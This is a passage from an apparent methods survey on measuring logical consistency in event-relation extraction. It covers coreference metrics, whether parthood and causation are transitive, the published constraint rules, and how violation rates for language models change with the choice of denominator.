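Wei and colleagues report exactly these figures for LLaMA-2, so it almost certainly linked nothing that the scorer could use. GPT-3.5 found some correct links, with a MUC score of up to 23.2, but its wrong links lowered its B-cubed score to between 92.4 and 93.3, below the score for linking nothing. A small model trained on the task scored 81.7 on MUC, but its B-cubed score of 98.1 was only 2.3 points above the score for linking nothing. This also affects Wei and colleagues' overall score, which averages the four relation types. LLaMA-2 scored 15.7 overall with one example, and 15.0 of those points came from coreference.

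Wang and colleagues report an average B-cubed score of 91% between pairs of annotators and call it satisfactory. By the same arithmetic, someone who linked nothing would have scored about 96% against the final labels, so the 91% is weak evidence that the annotators agreed on links.

*LegalCore* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 7.0 on MUC and 92.9 on B-cubed on a dataset of legal contracts. Judging by the dataset's cluster counts, a system that linked nothing would score about 96 on B-cubed there too, slightly more than even the paper's trained baseline (95.6).

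MUC has the opposite weakness. Finkel and Manning note that putting all the mentions in each document into one cluster scored 88.2 on an older news dataset, higher than any published system at the time. On MAVEN-ERE the same approach would score only about 15, because most events there have a single mention, but that is still higher than the 11.8 that GPT-3.5 scored with ten examples. Linking everything also produces no transitivity violations. A low violation count for coreference therefore means little unless researchers also report how often the model answered "yes" and how many of those links were right.

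### Subevents as parts

Parthood seems to be transitive. If lifting a stretcher is part of loading the ambulances, and the loading is part of the evacuation, then lifting the stretcher is part of the evacuation. Parthood is also asymmetric, so the evacuation can't be part of the loading. A part takes place within the time of its whole. These rules seem natural for the layered events in Hovy and colleagues' corpus of news about violence, such as a campaign that includes a bombing, which includes a blast.

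There are old doubts about whether parthood is always transitive. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, but it sounds odd to call the handle part of the house. Similarly, braking at a red light is part of driving patients to the next town, and the drive is part of an evacuation, but few annotators would list the braking as part of the evacuation.

The usual reply is that the braking is part of the evacuation, just too minor to mention. That works if "part" means any portion of what happened, but is less convincing if a subevent has to be a recognisable step. Hovy and colleagues define a subevent as an action within a "script", a stereotypical sequence of actions someone takes to reach a goal. Transitivity can fail under this definition, because braking belongs to the script for driving but not to the script for evacuating a clinic.

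The doubts affect only some violations. If a model predicts the first two links but not the third, its predictions may reflect the narrower sense of "part". If it predicts that the evacuation is part of the lifting of the stretcher, its predictions are inconsistent under any sense of "part", because the three events would form a cycle. Chen and colleagues include transitivity for subevents in their rules, while Wang and colleagues list transitivity rules only for temporal and causal relations. "A SUBEVENT B" means that A is part of B in Wang and colleagues' definition, but that B is part of A in Chen and colleagues' constraints, so a program that confuses the two would report many false violations.

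### Rules that link relation types

Two mentions of the same event have the same relations to other events. In *Logic Induced High-Order Reasoning Network for Event-Event Relation Extraction*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues give an example from a report on a storm in Japan, where "killed" and "died" refer to the same death. If "killed" comes before the disruption to air passengers, so does "died".

Chen and colleagues' list of three-event rules covers only half of this. It includes the rule that if A is the same event as B, and B is before C, then A is before C, but it has no rule for when A is before B and B is the same event as C. A model could therefore predict that the storm came before the power cut, that the power cut and the blackout were the same event, and that the storm overlapped the blackout, without breaking any rule on the list. The list has the same gap for OVERLAP, CONTAINS, ENDS-ON,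 CAUSE, PRECONDITION and SUBEVENT.

The endpoint test closes the gap, and it can include the other relation types as well. Each label adds comparisons between endpoints:

- A and B corefer: A⁻ = B⁻ and A⁺ = B⁺
- B is part of A: A⁻ ≤ B⁻ and B⁺ ≤ A⁺
- A causes B: A⁻ ≤ B⁻

The last line assumes only that a cause doesn't start after its effect. Now suppose a model answers that the storm A caused the power cut B, that the storm is the gale G, and that the power cut came before the gale. Then

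B⁻ < B⁺ < G⁻ = A⁻ ≤ B⁻,

and the power cut would have to start before it starts. The three labels belong to three different types, so checking each type separately would find nothing wrong. The endpoint test can't replace the check on clusters, though, because two different events may have the same endpoints.

Some published rules that link relation types don't hold. Huang and colleagues say that if a storm is the parent of a death, and the death came before some flight cancellations, then the storm must also be the parent of the cancellations. But an event that follows part of a storm may happen long after the storm is over. In the clinic story, a death during the storm would also come before the reopening, which is not part of the storm.

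### Eleven constraints on two events

A type conflict occurs when one pair of events has two labels of different types that can't both hold. Chen and colleagues check for type conflicts with 11 constraints, one for each label in the table, and base their inconsistency rate on these constraints. The table shows which exclusions follow from the meaning of the relations and which are conventions of the labelling scheme. "Causal" stands for both CAUSE and PRECONDITION.

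| Label for A and B | Excluded by meaning | Excluded only by convention |
|---|---|---|
| COREFERENCE | causal, SUBEVENT, all temporal labels except SIMULTANEOUS | SIMULTANEOUS |
| NO_TEMPORAL | nothing | causal, SUBEVENT |
| BEFORE | COREFERENCE, SUBEVENT | nothing |
| OVERLAP | COREFERENCE, SUBEVENT | nothing |
| CONTAINS | COREFERENCE | causal |
| SIMULTANEOUS | nothing | COREFERENCE, causal, SUBEVENT |
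| ENDS-ON | COREFERENCE, SUBEVENT | causal |
| BEGINS-ON | COREFERENCE | causal, SUBEVENT |
| CAUSE | COREFERENCE, SUBEVENT | all temporal labels except BEFORE and OVERLAP |
| PRECONDITION | COREFERENCE, SUBEVENT | all temporal labels except BEFORE and OVERLAP |
| SUBEVENT | COREFERENCE, causal, BEFORE, OVERLAP, ENDS-ON | NO_TEMPORAL, SIMULTANEOUS, BEGINS-ON |

Many exclusions are listed twice, once under each of the two labels involved. Without the duplicates, the exclusions forbid 27 combinations. Of these, 13 follow from the meanings of the labels and 14 are conventions.

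The scheme leaves the temporal label blank when two mentions refer to the same event. If "the storm" and "the gale" are one event, and so happen at the same time, a model that labels the pair both COREFERENCE and SIMULTANEOUS is correct, but the constraints count its answer as a conflict.

The causal conventions matter more. Chen and colleagues allow a cause only if it is BEFORE its effect or OVERLAPs it. But a storm that blows all day can cause a power cut from ten until eleven, so a cause can contain its effect. A cause can also end at the moment its effect begins. Even simultaneous causation seems possible, since one end of a seesaw going down makes the other end go up. All ten forbidden combinations of a causal and a temporal label are conventions of this kind. The meanings of the labels do rule out an effect that starts before its cause, such as A BEFORE B together with B CAUSE A. The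 constraints exclude this only indirectly. A BEFORE B requires NO_TEMPORAL for the pair (B, A), because the scheme has no "after" label, and NO_TEMPORAL excludes a causal label.

A subevent can start or end at the same time as the event it belongs to, but the constraints require the larger event to start earlier and end later. For example, loading the ambulances is part of an evacuation and may begin at the same moment, and supervising the evacuation may last from its start to its finish.

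The rule against causal labels between an event and its subevent is less clear-cut. It follows from the usual view that a cause and its effect are separate events. But loading the ambulances was part of the evacuation, and nobody would have loaded them without it, so MAVEN-ERE's definition of PRECONDITION, read literally, makes the evacuation a precondition of its own subevent.

Chen and colleagues say they derived the constraints from realistic data. In MAVEN-ERE, however, some of the constraints hold because of the annotation procedure. Wang and colleagues had annotators look for causal relations only among pairs already labelled BEFORE or OVERLAP, and for subevents only among pairs labelled CONTAINS. The gold labels would therefore obey these constraints even if many events in the articles did not, as when a storm causes a power cut that starts and ends during the storm.

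The conventions still matter for accuracy, because if a model labels a pair both CONTAINS and CAUSE, at least one label must be wrong against the MAVEN-ERE gold labels. But a model can't infer these conventions from the meanings of the words, so breaking them is poor evidence of bad reasoning unless the prompt states them. For example, ChatGPT answered that a fire was simultaneous with a collapse and also caused it. The temporal label is probably wrong, but we know that from the fact that fires usually burn for a while before buildings collapse, not from a rule that causes can never be simultaneous with their effects.

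The number of conflicts also depends on how a scheme groups its labels. Huang and colleagues make coreference and the two directions of parthood alternative answers to a single question. A model that gives only one answer can't label two events as both coreferent and part and whole, so that conflict never appears in its results.

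## Whether causal relations chain

Wang et al. and Chen et al. both list the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The matching rule for "before" follows from the order of points on a time line, but the causal rule has no such derivation, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether causation is transitive. The dispute affects what researchers may count as a violation. Suppose a model answers that the storm caused the power cut and the power cut caused the evacuation, but that the storm did not cause the evacuation. If causation is transitive, these answers contradict each other. If it isn't, the last answer may still be wrong, but researchers would have to check the article to find out.

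### Causation as a chain of dependence

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) starts with causal dependence, where one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. To test whether the clinic's evacuation depends on the power cut, we imagine that the power stayed on, with everything else as close to the real situation as possible, and ask whether the clinic still evacuated.

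Dependence alone misses some causes, because a backup would have produced the same effect. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, gives the example of a trainee assassin whose supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. The trainee's shot causes the victim's death, but the death doesn't depend on it, because the supervisor would have fired instead.

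Lewis deals with such cases by looking for intermediate events. By the time the trainee's bullet is in the air, the supervisor has already held back. If the bullet had vanished at that moment, the victim would have lived, so the death depends on the bullet's flight, which in turn depends on the shot. Lewis counts one event as a cause of another whenever a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second.

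Causation is then transitive by definition, because two chains joined end to end make a longer chain. Dependence is not transitive. In the assassin case, the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the shot, but the death does not depend on the shot.

### The boulder and the dog bite

Hitchcock discusses two cases in which Lewis's chains seem to lead to the wrong answer. In the first, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not come loose and, once it was rolling, would not have survived without ducking. These two dependences form a chain from the boulder to the survival, so Lewis has to call the boulder a cause of the survival. Most people would say that the boulder nearly killed the hiker, who would have survived if it had stayed where it was.

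The second case comes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist plans to set off a bomb by pushing a button. A dog bites the terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist pushes the button with the left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed push and the push caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, writes this case as a small set of equations, which show where the chain breaks. Let D be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be 0 for no push, 1 for a push with the right hand and 2 for a push with the left. Then

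P = D + 1, and the bomb explodes if P is 1 or 2.

The bite changes P from 1 to 2. The explosion depends on P not being 0, and the dog cannot make P 0.

Hitchcock argues that these cases also undermine the reason for wanting chains. In the assassin case, everyone sees at once that the shot caused the death, even though the chain is hard to find because we have to imagine a bullet vanishing in mid-air. Nobody sees causation in the boulder case, where the chain is obvious. If we recognised causes by their chains, we would expect the opposite. Hitchcock explains the assassin case without a chain by noting that if the trainee had not fired, and the supervisor still had not, the victim would have lived. No similar test makes the boulder a cause of the survival, because without a boulder the hiker lives whether or not he ducks. Hitchcock takes this to show that we lose nothing by giving up transitivity,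 but doesn't regard it as a conclusive refutation.

### Two ways to keep the rule

Hall (2000), in *Causation and the Price of Transitivity*, defends transitivity, noting that many people regard it as a "bedrock datum" about causation. Keeping it requires giving up the principle that an event causes whatever depends on it. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, develops this into a distinction between dependence, which is not transitive, and production, which is. To produce an event is to help bring it about. On this view, ducking did not produce the hiker's survival. It only prevented something that would have killed the hiker, so the chain of production has a gap and the boulder case is not a counterexample.

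The dog bite needs a different answer, because the push certainly helped to produce the explosion. A defender of transitivity can say that the bite affected only which hand the terrorist used, which made no difference to the bomb. The two links would then concern different features of the push, much as a model may interpret "bombing" broadly in one coreference question and narrowly in the next. This seems a fair diagnosis, but someone who has only the labels can't use it, because the push is labelled as the same event in both links.

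Halpern accepts that the rule fails in general and asks when it holds. One set of sufficient conditions uses default states, which are what happens if nobody does anything. The second event must stay in its default state if the first does, and the third must stay in its default state if the first two do. A billiards shot that sends one ball into another meets these conditions. So does the clinic story, because there is no power cut without a storm, and no evacuation if there is neither a storm nor a power cut.

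Halpern's other set of conditions does not need defaults. First, changes to the first event must be able to put the second into every state it can have. The dog bite example fails this condition. Second, the first event must influence the third only through the second. The boulder example fails this condition because the boulder both threatens the hiker directly and makes the hiker duck. The body's regulation of temperature also fails it. Hot weather warms the body, which triggers sweating and other responses that bring it back to normal, but we wouldn't say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature.

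Halpern suggests that people find transitivity natural because most everyday cases satisfy such conditions, though his evidence is introspection and an informal poll of colleagues. Transitivity may fail more often in news and history than in billiards, because news and history contain many warnings, retreats and evacuations made in response to a threat. As in the hiker example, the threat often causes a response that leads to a good outcome, but the threat does not cause that outcome.

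### The rules for CAUSE and PRECONDITION

Models in this research choose between MAVEN-ERE's two causal labels, CAUSE (the effect is inevitable) and PRECONDITION (the effect would not have happened otherwise), rather than answering questions about causation in general. PRECONDITION makes up 82% of the causal labels and is almost exactly Lewis's causal dependence, which Lewis and Hall agree is not transitive. The table checks the six published rules against the definitions.

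| A to B, then B to C | Conclusion for A to C | Listed by | Whether it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSE, CAUSE | CAUSE | both | yes, if "inevitable" means implication |
| PRECONDITION, PRECONDITION | PRECONDITION | both | only if C is impossible without B |
| CAUSE, PRECONDITION | PRECONDITION | Wang and colleagues | only if A was also necessary for B, and C is impossible without B |
| PRECONDITION, CAUSE | CAUSE | Chen and colleagues | no |
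| CAUSE, C is part of B | CAUSE | Chen and colleagues | only if B is impossible without C |
| PRECONDITION, C is part of B | PRECONDITION | Chen and colleagues | only if C is impossible outside B |

The first rule works if "inevitable" means that, in the circumstances, A cannot happen without B. If the storm guarantees the power cut and the power cut guarantees the evacuation, the storm guarantees the evacuation. "Inevitable" can't mean merely that B would happen if A did, in Lewis's sense of "would", because Lewis counts that statement as true whenever both events happened. The storm would then be a CAUSE of a concert that took place two towns away.

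On the reading that makes the rule valid, however, the boulder is a CAUSE of the hiker's survival, because given the boulder, the hiker was bound to duck, and having ducked, was bound to survive. The rule holds here only because the label doesn't have the ordinary meaning of "cause". A model that uses the ordinary meaning could accept both links and reasonably reject the conclusion.

For PRECONDITION, suppose that a patient at the clinic was on a ventilator and recovered after the evacuation. Without the power cut, the clinic would not have evacuated, and without the evacuation, the patient would have died. But without the power cut, the patient would have stayed in bed and recovered anyway, so the power cut was not a precondition of the recovery.

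This happens because the two links involve different imagined situations. *Causality and the Transitivity of Counterfactuals* explains, in Lewis's terms, that the most similar worlds where one thing holds may not be the most similar worlds where the next one does. We remove the power cut by imagining an ordinary Wednesday at the clinic, but we remove the evacuation by imagining the patients still in their beds with the power off. The patient dies only in the second situation.

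The chain does hold when the second event is strictly necessary for the third. A clinic that never closed cannot reopen. If the evacuation was the only way the clinic could have closed, and it would not have evacuated without the power cut, then the power cut was a precondition of the reopening. Both cases have the same labels, so a program given only the labels can't distinguish the recovery from the reopening.

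The two lists also disagree about mixed chains. Chen and colleagues conclude CAUSE from PRECONDITION followed by CAUSE. But building the power line decades ago was a precondition of the power cut, and it did not make the evacuation inevitable, even if the power cut did. Wang and colleagues instead give a rule for CAUSE followed by PRECONDITION, which fails when something else would have brought about the middle event. For example, lightning may make a fire inevitable, and the fire may be a precondition of rebuilding the house. But if a faulty heater was about to start a fire anyway, the rebuilding did not depend on the lightning.

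Annotators may have used CAUSE for causes that were necessary as well as sufficient. If so, and if the second link is strict, the conclusion of Wang and colleagues' rule follows. This reading doesn't make Chen and colleagues' rule valid, because it would support PRECONDITION as the conclusion, not CAUSE. Their fine-tuning questions therefore teach an invalid inference.

The definitions also leave out the order of events in time. In a case study by Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT had the information that A was a precondition of B and inferred that B causes A, which they treat as a mistake. Yet if B is strictly impossible without A, then A is inevitable given B, which is the literal definition of B CAUSE A. The inference is wrong because a cause has to start before its effect, and neither definition includes this requirement.

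### Causes of wholes and causes of parts

Chen and colleagues also infer that if A causes B and C is part of B, then A causes C. Suppose a storm made an evacuation inevitable, and a nurse dropped a stretcher on the way out. Dropping the stretcher was part of the evacuation, but the storm did not make that inevitable. If this particular evacuation would have been a different event without the dropped stretcher, then the storm did not make this evacuation inevitable either, so the first premise is false.

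The version with PRECONDITION has a similar problem. One patient may already have had an ambulance booked for Wednesday, for a transfer to another hospital. That ride became part of the evacuation but would have happened without the power cut.

In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis describes a case in which something like the rule works. A depression causes a wave of bankruptcies. It's hard to say what would have happened without the whole depression, but easier to say that one part of it bankrupted one firm. Lewis calls this piecemeal causation, and requires every part of the effect to depend on some part of the cause, directly or through a chain. People usually speak more loosely, and would still say the depression caused the wave if a few of the firms would have failed anyway.

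The rule can even conflict with Chen and colleagues' own constraints on two events. Suppose the storm causes the evacuation, starts before it and ends partway through. As part of the evacuation, the staff load the ambulances while the storm is still blowing. The two-event constraints allow the storm to cause the evacuation because the two overlap, but they rule out a causal label between the storm and the loading because the storm contains the loading. The three-event rule requires that label because the loading is part of the evacuation. A model can't satisfy both, even though this sequence of events is possible.

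### Gold labels that assume the rule

The causal labels in MAVEN-ERE cannot show whether people judge causation to be transitive. Annotators who had marked the causal links from A to B and from B to C could leave the link from A to C for a program to add, so if the labels contain few broken chains, that is a result of the procedure.

The annotators could also skip some links involving subevents, including those inferred from a whole event to its parts, and those from A to C when A is part of B and B is a precondition of C. Under the second rule, if the ambulance driver brakes at a red light during the evacuation, and the evacuation is a precondition of the reopening, then the braking has a causal link to the reopening.

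About 13,900 causal links (23.9%) follow from others, and annotators may never have judged an unknown number of these directly. It is also unclear what the program added for mixed chains. The instructions let annotators skip the link implied by a PRECONDITION link followed by a CAUSE link, but the published rules don't give a label for that combination.

This also affects scores. If five events each cause the next, there are four direct links, and completing the chain gives ten in total. A model that finds only the four direct links then has a recall of 40%, even if a careful reader would reject some of the other six. In the ventilator case, if annotators had marked both links, the program would have added a false one, and a model would be penalized for correctly leaving it out.

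In a fair test of transitivity, annotators would judge the relation between the first and last events of a chain without first labeling the links in between. The result would still depend on whether the question used the ordinary word "cause" or one of MAVEN-ERE's definitions.

### Which causal contradictions to count

Causal cycles can be counted as errors even if causation isn't transitive. Since MAVEN-ERE allows causal labels only alongside BEFORE or OVERLAP, a cause always starts before its effect. A cycle of CAUSE links, PRECONDITION links or a mixture of the two is therefore impossible for the same reason as a cycle of BEFORE labels.

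For the same reason, it is safe to count a prediction that places an effect before its cause as a violation, even across a chain. If A causes B and B causes C, then C cannot be BEFORE A, even though the two causal links do not determine the causal label for A and C.

Lewis would not accept this as true of causation in general, because he refuses to rule out causal loops in advance. He also rejects a definition that puts causes before effects, since some legitimate physical theories posit backward or simultaneous causation. These possibilities matter little for articles about events such as storms and battles.

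Feedback is a more practical exception. When a loudspeaker howls, the sound in the air and the signal in the wires sustain each other, so Lewis says that each causes the other piecemeal. Panic and looting in a city might cause each other in the same way. In MAVEN-ERE, labeling two events as causes of each other is still a violation, because one of them has to start first. In a dataset that lets a cause and its effect start together, cycles need to be checked, because a cycle may mean only that all the events started at once.

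If a model links A to B and B to C but leaves A–C blank, the missing link is not a reliable sign of a transitivity violation. For most combinations of labels, the two links do not imply any relation between A and C, and where they do, the blank is at most an omission. An explicit "no causal relation" for A and C is a contradiction only if both links are labeled CAUSE, the prompt defines CAUSE as implication, and the negative answer means that A did not make C inevitable, rather than that the article leaves the question open.

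## Rates of violation and what they divide by

Once researchers have settled which combinations of labels are contradictory, they can easily count them. Converting the count to a percentage is harder because they must also choose a denominator, which varies between papers. The four-event story is small enough to work out most of the rates by hand.

### One cycle, three percentages

The model compared four events in pairs, the storm (A), the power cut (B), the evacuation (C) and the reopening (D). It labeled A before B, B before C, C before A, and each of A, B and C before D. Only one of the four triples, A–B–C, is contradictory, so the share of violated triples is 1/4, or 25%.

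Another option is to divide by the number of times the rule applies. The transitivity of "before" applies wherever the model puts one event before a second and the second before a third, which happens six times in the story.

| The model's two labels | What they imply | The model's third label |
|---|---|---|
| A before B, B before C | A before C | C before A (violation) |
| B before C, C before A | B before A | A before B (violation) |
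| C before A, A before B | C before B | B before C (violation) |
| A before B, B before D | A before D | A before D |
| B before C, C before D | B before D | B before D |
| C before A, A before D | C before D | C before D |

Three of the six applications of the rule fail, or 50%. This is higher than the share of contradictory triples because the rule applies three times to a cycle but only once to three events in a possible order. If the model labels every pair "before" or "after", and a share *g* of the triples is contradictory, the share of failed applications is 3*g*/(1 + 2*g*).

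The third option is to count documents with at least one violation. That is one out of one, or 100%.

A single wrong label can produce different violation rates depending on whether we count triples, rule applications or documents, and the differences grow in longer texts. Suppose an article has 25 events in strict sequence, and a model labels all 300 pairs correctly except that it puts the last event before the first. Of the 2,300 triples, the 23 that include both of these events are contradictory. The violation rate is 1% of triples, 3% of rule applications and 100% of documents. If the model's only error had instead been to reverse two neighbouring events, its accuracy would be the same but all three rates would be zero.

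### Global and conditional violation

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, defined two rates that work for any rule of the form "if L, then R". For triples of events, they are

global violation = triples that break a rule / all triples

conditional violation = triples that break a rule / triples in which the "if" part of a rule holds.

In the story, both rates are 25%, because each of the four triples contains a chain of two "before" labels. The 50% above differs from both because they count a triple once, no matter how many times it breaks a rule.

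A model can lower its global rate by rarely predicting the labels that make a rule apply. The conditional rate corrects for this, but it doesn't show how often the rule applied, so 50% may mean one triple out of two or a million out of two million. Li and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both rates.

Their own results, now mainly of historical interest, show how much the denominator matters. They studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Under one of their rules, if sentence 1 entails sentence 2, and sentence 2 contradicts sentence 3, then sentence 1 contradicts sentence 3. They trained BERT, an early and small language model, on two standard datasets and tested it on 100,000 triples of image captions. The global violation rate was 4.5% and the conditional rate was 14.8%. Dividing the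 first by the second shows that some rule applied in about 30% of the triples.

For the rule just mentioned, the global rate was 1.8% and the conditional rate was 49.6%. The rule applied in fewer than 4% of the triples, but BERT broke it in about half of those. After further training to obey the rules, BERT's global rate for this rule fell to 0.2%, while the conditional rate only fell to 46.5%. BERT was now answering "neutral" for about 84% of pairs, up from 60%, so the rule applied even less often. Someone who saw only the global rate would think that BERT had almost stopped breaking the rule. A model that always answered "neutral" would have a global rate of zero and an undefined conditional rate, because the denominator would be zero.

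Conditional rates are also easy to misread. Li and colleagues tested whether BERT treats contradiction as symmetric, and found a conditional violation rate of about 60%. This is a share of the pairs for which BERT found a contradiction in at least one direction. In one run, it found a contradiction in both directions for 10,712 pairs and in only one direction for 16,091, and 16,091 out of 26,803 is 60%. Li and colleagues instead explain the rate as a 60% chance that, if BERT finds a contradiction in one direction, its answer in the other direction is inconsistent. But of the 18,679 contradictions BERT found from the first sentence to the second in that run, it failed to find 7,967 in reverse, which is 43%.

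### Converse violations and contradicted answers

Sakhawat and colleagues, whose models filled in a grid with both directions of every pair, report a rate for converses:

converse violation = pairs whose two answers are not converses / pairs answered in both directions.

The story has no converse violation rate because the model labelled each pair only once. If the model also gave the correct converse of each label (B after A, C after B, A after C, and D after the other three), the rate would be 0%, but the labels would still contain the cycle. The rate is calculated by checking each pair separately, so it doesn't count contradictions that involve three events.

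Sakhawat and colleagues also report how many answers conflict with the model's own answers about other pairs:

contradicted answers = answers that conflict with a relation implied by the answers for two other pairs / all answers.

In the story, "B before C" and "C before A" imply "B before A", which contradicts the answer "A before B". The answers for B–C and A–C are contradicted in the same way, so the rate is three out of six answers, or 50%.

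Only one of those three answers is wrong, so this is not an error rate. In the article with 25 events, the single wrong label leads to 47 of the 300 answers (16%) being contradicted, and 46 of those are correct. The rate also isn't comparable to the share of violated triples. For the most consistent model that Sakhawat and colleagues tested, 0.12% of triples were violated but 0.9% of answers were contradicted.

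Some violations don't affect this rate, because it only uses pairs of answers that imply exactly one relation. For example, the answers A overlaps B, B overlaps C and A contains C can't all be true, and checking the triple against the full composition rules reveals this. But no two of these answers imply a single relation for the remaining pair of events, so none of the answers counts as contradicted.

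### When a pair has "no relation"

Now suppose the model answers "no relation" for the power cut B and the reopening D, and its other five labels stay the same. Going through the triples again:

- A–B–C is still a cycle.
- A–C–D is still consistent, with C before A, A before D and C before D.
- A–B–D no longer contains a chain. A is before both B and D, which implies nothing about B and D.
- B–C–D contains the chain B before C, C before D. It implies B before D, but the model answered "no relation".

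Three of the four triples therefore contain a chain. If "no relation" contradicts "before", two triples are violated, so the global rate is 2/4 and the conditional rate is 2/3. If "no relation" leaves the order open, one triple is violated, and the rates are 1/4 and 1/3. The table gives the other rates.

| Rate | Original labels | "No relation" as a contradiction | "No relation" as silence |
|---|---|---|---|
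| Global violation | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Conditional violation | 1/4 = 25% | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Violated share of fully labelled triples | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Failed rule applications | 3/6 = 50% | 4/5 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Contradicted answers | 3/6 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Documents with a violation | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |

The predictions in the last column contain the same contradiction as before but one fewer label. Four of the six rates go up because omitting that label removes consistent triples, rule applications or answers from the denominator. Omitting a label in the cycle, such as C before A, would have removed the contradiction.

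The correct column depends on what the label means. In natural language inference, "neutral" is a definite answer, so Li and colleagues are right to count it as a violation when their rules require a contradiction. In most event datasets, though, "no relation" can also mean "unclear", so a program that did the same would count many omissions as contradictions. For those datasets, it is safer to treat the label as a missing answer and report the number of omissions separately.

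### Logical Inconsistency concerns a single pair

Chen and colleagues report a score called Logical Inconsistency, which sounds as if it covered transitivity but doesn't. The four labels that a model gives each pair, one per relation type, form six combinations of two, and the score for the pair is

Logical Inconsistency = conflicting combinations / 6.

A combination of relation types conflicts if it violates one of the 11 constraints on two events. When ChatGPT labelled the fire and the collapse "simultaneous" and "cause", one of the six combinations for that pair conflicted, so the score was 1/6, or 16.7%. This six is unrelated to the six pairs formed by the four events of the clinic story.

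The formula uses only one pair of events at a time, so it can't detect a transitivity violation. Suppose the model in the story adds "not coreferent", "no causal relation" and "no subevent" to each of its six temporal labels. Every pair then scores 0%, but the cycle remains. The test data is also poorly suited to checking transitivity. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 event pairs from the 710 articles in the validation part of MAVEN-ERE, so few articles can have supplied all three pairs of a triple. They also left out pairs with no relation in the gold labels, so the score doesn't cover relations that a model wrongly predicts between unrelated events.

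A model that answers "no" to all four relation types scores 0% on this measure, but one that answers "cause" and gives no temporal relation has a conflict, because the constraints don't allow a causal label without a temporal one.

The published values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Chen and colleagues report 50.7% for GPT-4 on MAVEN-ERE with a plain prompt, which would mean an average of three conflicts per pair. Only a very inconsistent answer would contain three, such as one that calls two events simultaneous, cause and effect, and whole and part. The values may instead be the share of answers with at least one conflict, which is how Chen and colleagues describe their pilot study. On a second dataset, Causal-TimeBank, they scored only temporal and causal relations, which leaves one combination, so a single conflict presumably counts as 100% there and 16.7% on MAVEN-ERE.

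### "Transitivity fixable" is mostly about omissions

Two papers report a figure called "transitivity fixable", and they define it differently. Wang and colleagues count how many of a model's mistakes the transitivity rules could correct, given its other predictions:

fixable share = mistakes that the rules can correct / all mistakes.

Wei and colleagues take the model's correct predictions, add everything that follows from them, and measure how much the F1 score improves:

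fixable gain = F1 with the added relations − F1 without them.

Neither figure is a count of contradictions. For example, two models could read the clinic story, where the correct order is A, B, C, D and there are six BEFORE relations to find. The first gives only A before B, B before C and C before D. The second gives the six labels that contain the cycle.

| | Three correct labels, three blanks | Six labels with a cycle |
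|---|---|---|
| Violated triples | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mistakes | 3 omissions | 1 false relation, 1 omission |
| Fixable share | 3/3 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| F1 before and after | 66.7 → 100 | 83.3 → 92.3 |
| Fixable gain | 33.3 points | 9.0 points |

The second model's mistake about A and C counts twice, because it predicts C before A and misses A before C. Under the rules, the missing relation follows from A before B and B before C. The first model's predictions never contradict each other, yet its figure is higher under both definitions.

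Wang and colleagues found that 0.85% of temporal mistakes and 0.23% of causal mistakes were fixable for RoBERTa, a small model they had trained on MAVEN-ERE. For GPT-3.5, Wei and colleagues report temporal gains of 7.40 and 6.02 F1 points with two prompts, and causal gains of 0 and 0.43. Wang's figures are percentages of mistakes and Wei's are differences between F1 scores, so comparing them doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 makes more fixable mistakes than RoBERTa. The two measures are easy to confuse because Wei and colleagues print their gains in a table of error rates, beside the percentages of false positives and false negatives.

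A low fixable share doesn't show that a model respects transitivity, either. It could mean that the model has largely learned the rules, as Wang and colleagues suggest about their small percentages. But a model that predicts no relations also has a fixable share of zero, because there are no predictions to apply the rules to. Mistakes can also be unfixable because the model got the neighbouring relations wrong.

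The gain that Wei and colleagues measure also depends on using gold labels to identify the correct predictions. Without those labels, a program would have to apply the rules to every prediction. From the cycle in the story, it would derive the correct A before C, but also the incorrect B before A and C before B.

### Missing answers

A program can check a triple directly only if all three of its pairs have labels, so a moderate loss of answers means a large loss of triples. In Sakhawat and colleagues' test, the four usable models answered between 34.5% and 60% of the pairs. If the blanks fell at random, the lowest coverage would leave 4% of the triples complete (0.345³) and the highest would leave 22% (0.6³).

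Three of the models left far more cells blank in long passages. They answered at least 96.8% of cells in passages with 8 to 15 events, but only 9.9% to 33.6% in passages with more than 40. Triples from short passages are therefore overrepresented among those that a program can check. The models also answered different cells, so a difference between their violation rates may partly reflect which passages each one completed.

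Filling in missing answers can also distort the rates. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote a second parser that recovers cells from rows of the wrong length. Where a cell is still missing, the parser fills it by inverting the answer for the opposite direction. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the two answers then agree automatically, so the pair shouldn't count in the converse violation rate.

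When the model lists the relations it finds, an omitted pair can count as a contradiction only if the instructions say that unlisted pairs have no relation.

### Questions in one direction only

A researcher who asks about each pair only once can't measure a converse violation rate. With labels such as those of MAVEN-ERE, which has BEFORE but no "after", cycles can disappear too. Suppose the researcher always asks for the relation of the event mentioned earlier to the one mentioned later. A model that wrongly places the evacuation before the storm has no label for this when asked about the storm and the evacuation, so the best it can do is answer NO_TEMPORAL. Its labels are then A before B, B before C, and NO_TEMPORAL for the third pair. Every BEFORE points forward in the text, so the labels can't form a cycle. The global violation rate drops from 25% to zero, or stays at 25% if NO_TEMPORAL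 counts as a contradiction, although the model's mistake is the same.

The checking program can cause a similar loss. If it reads each triple only in text order and has a transitivity rule for "before" but not for "after", it catches a cycle labelled before, before, after but misses the reverse cycle, labelled after, after, before. Converting every "after" to "before" and trying all orders of the three events fixes this.

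### Rare labels

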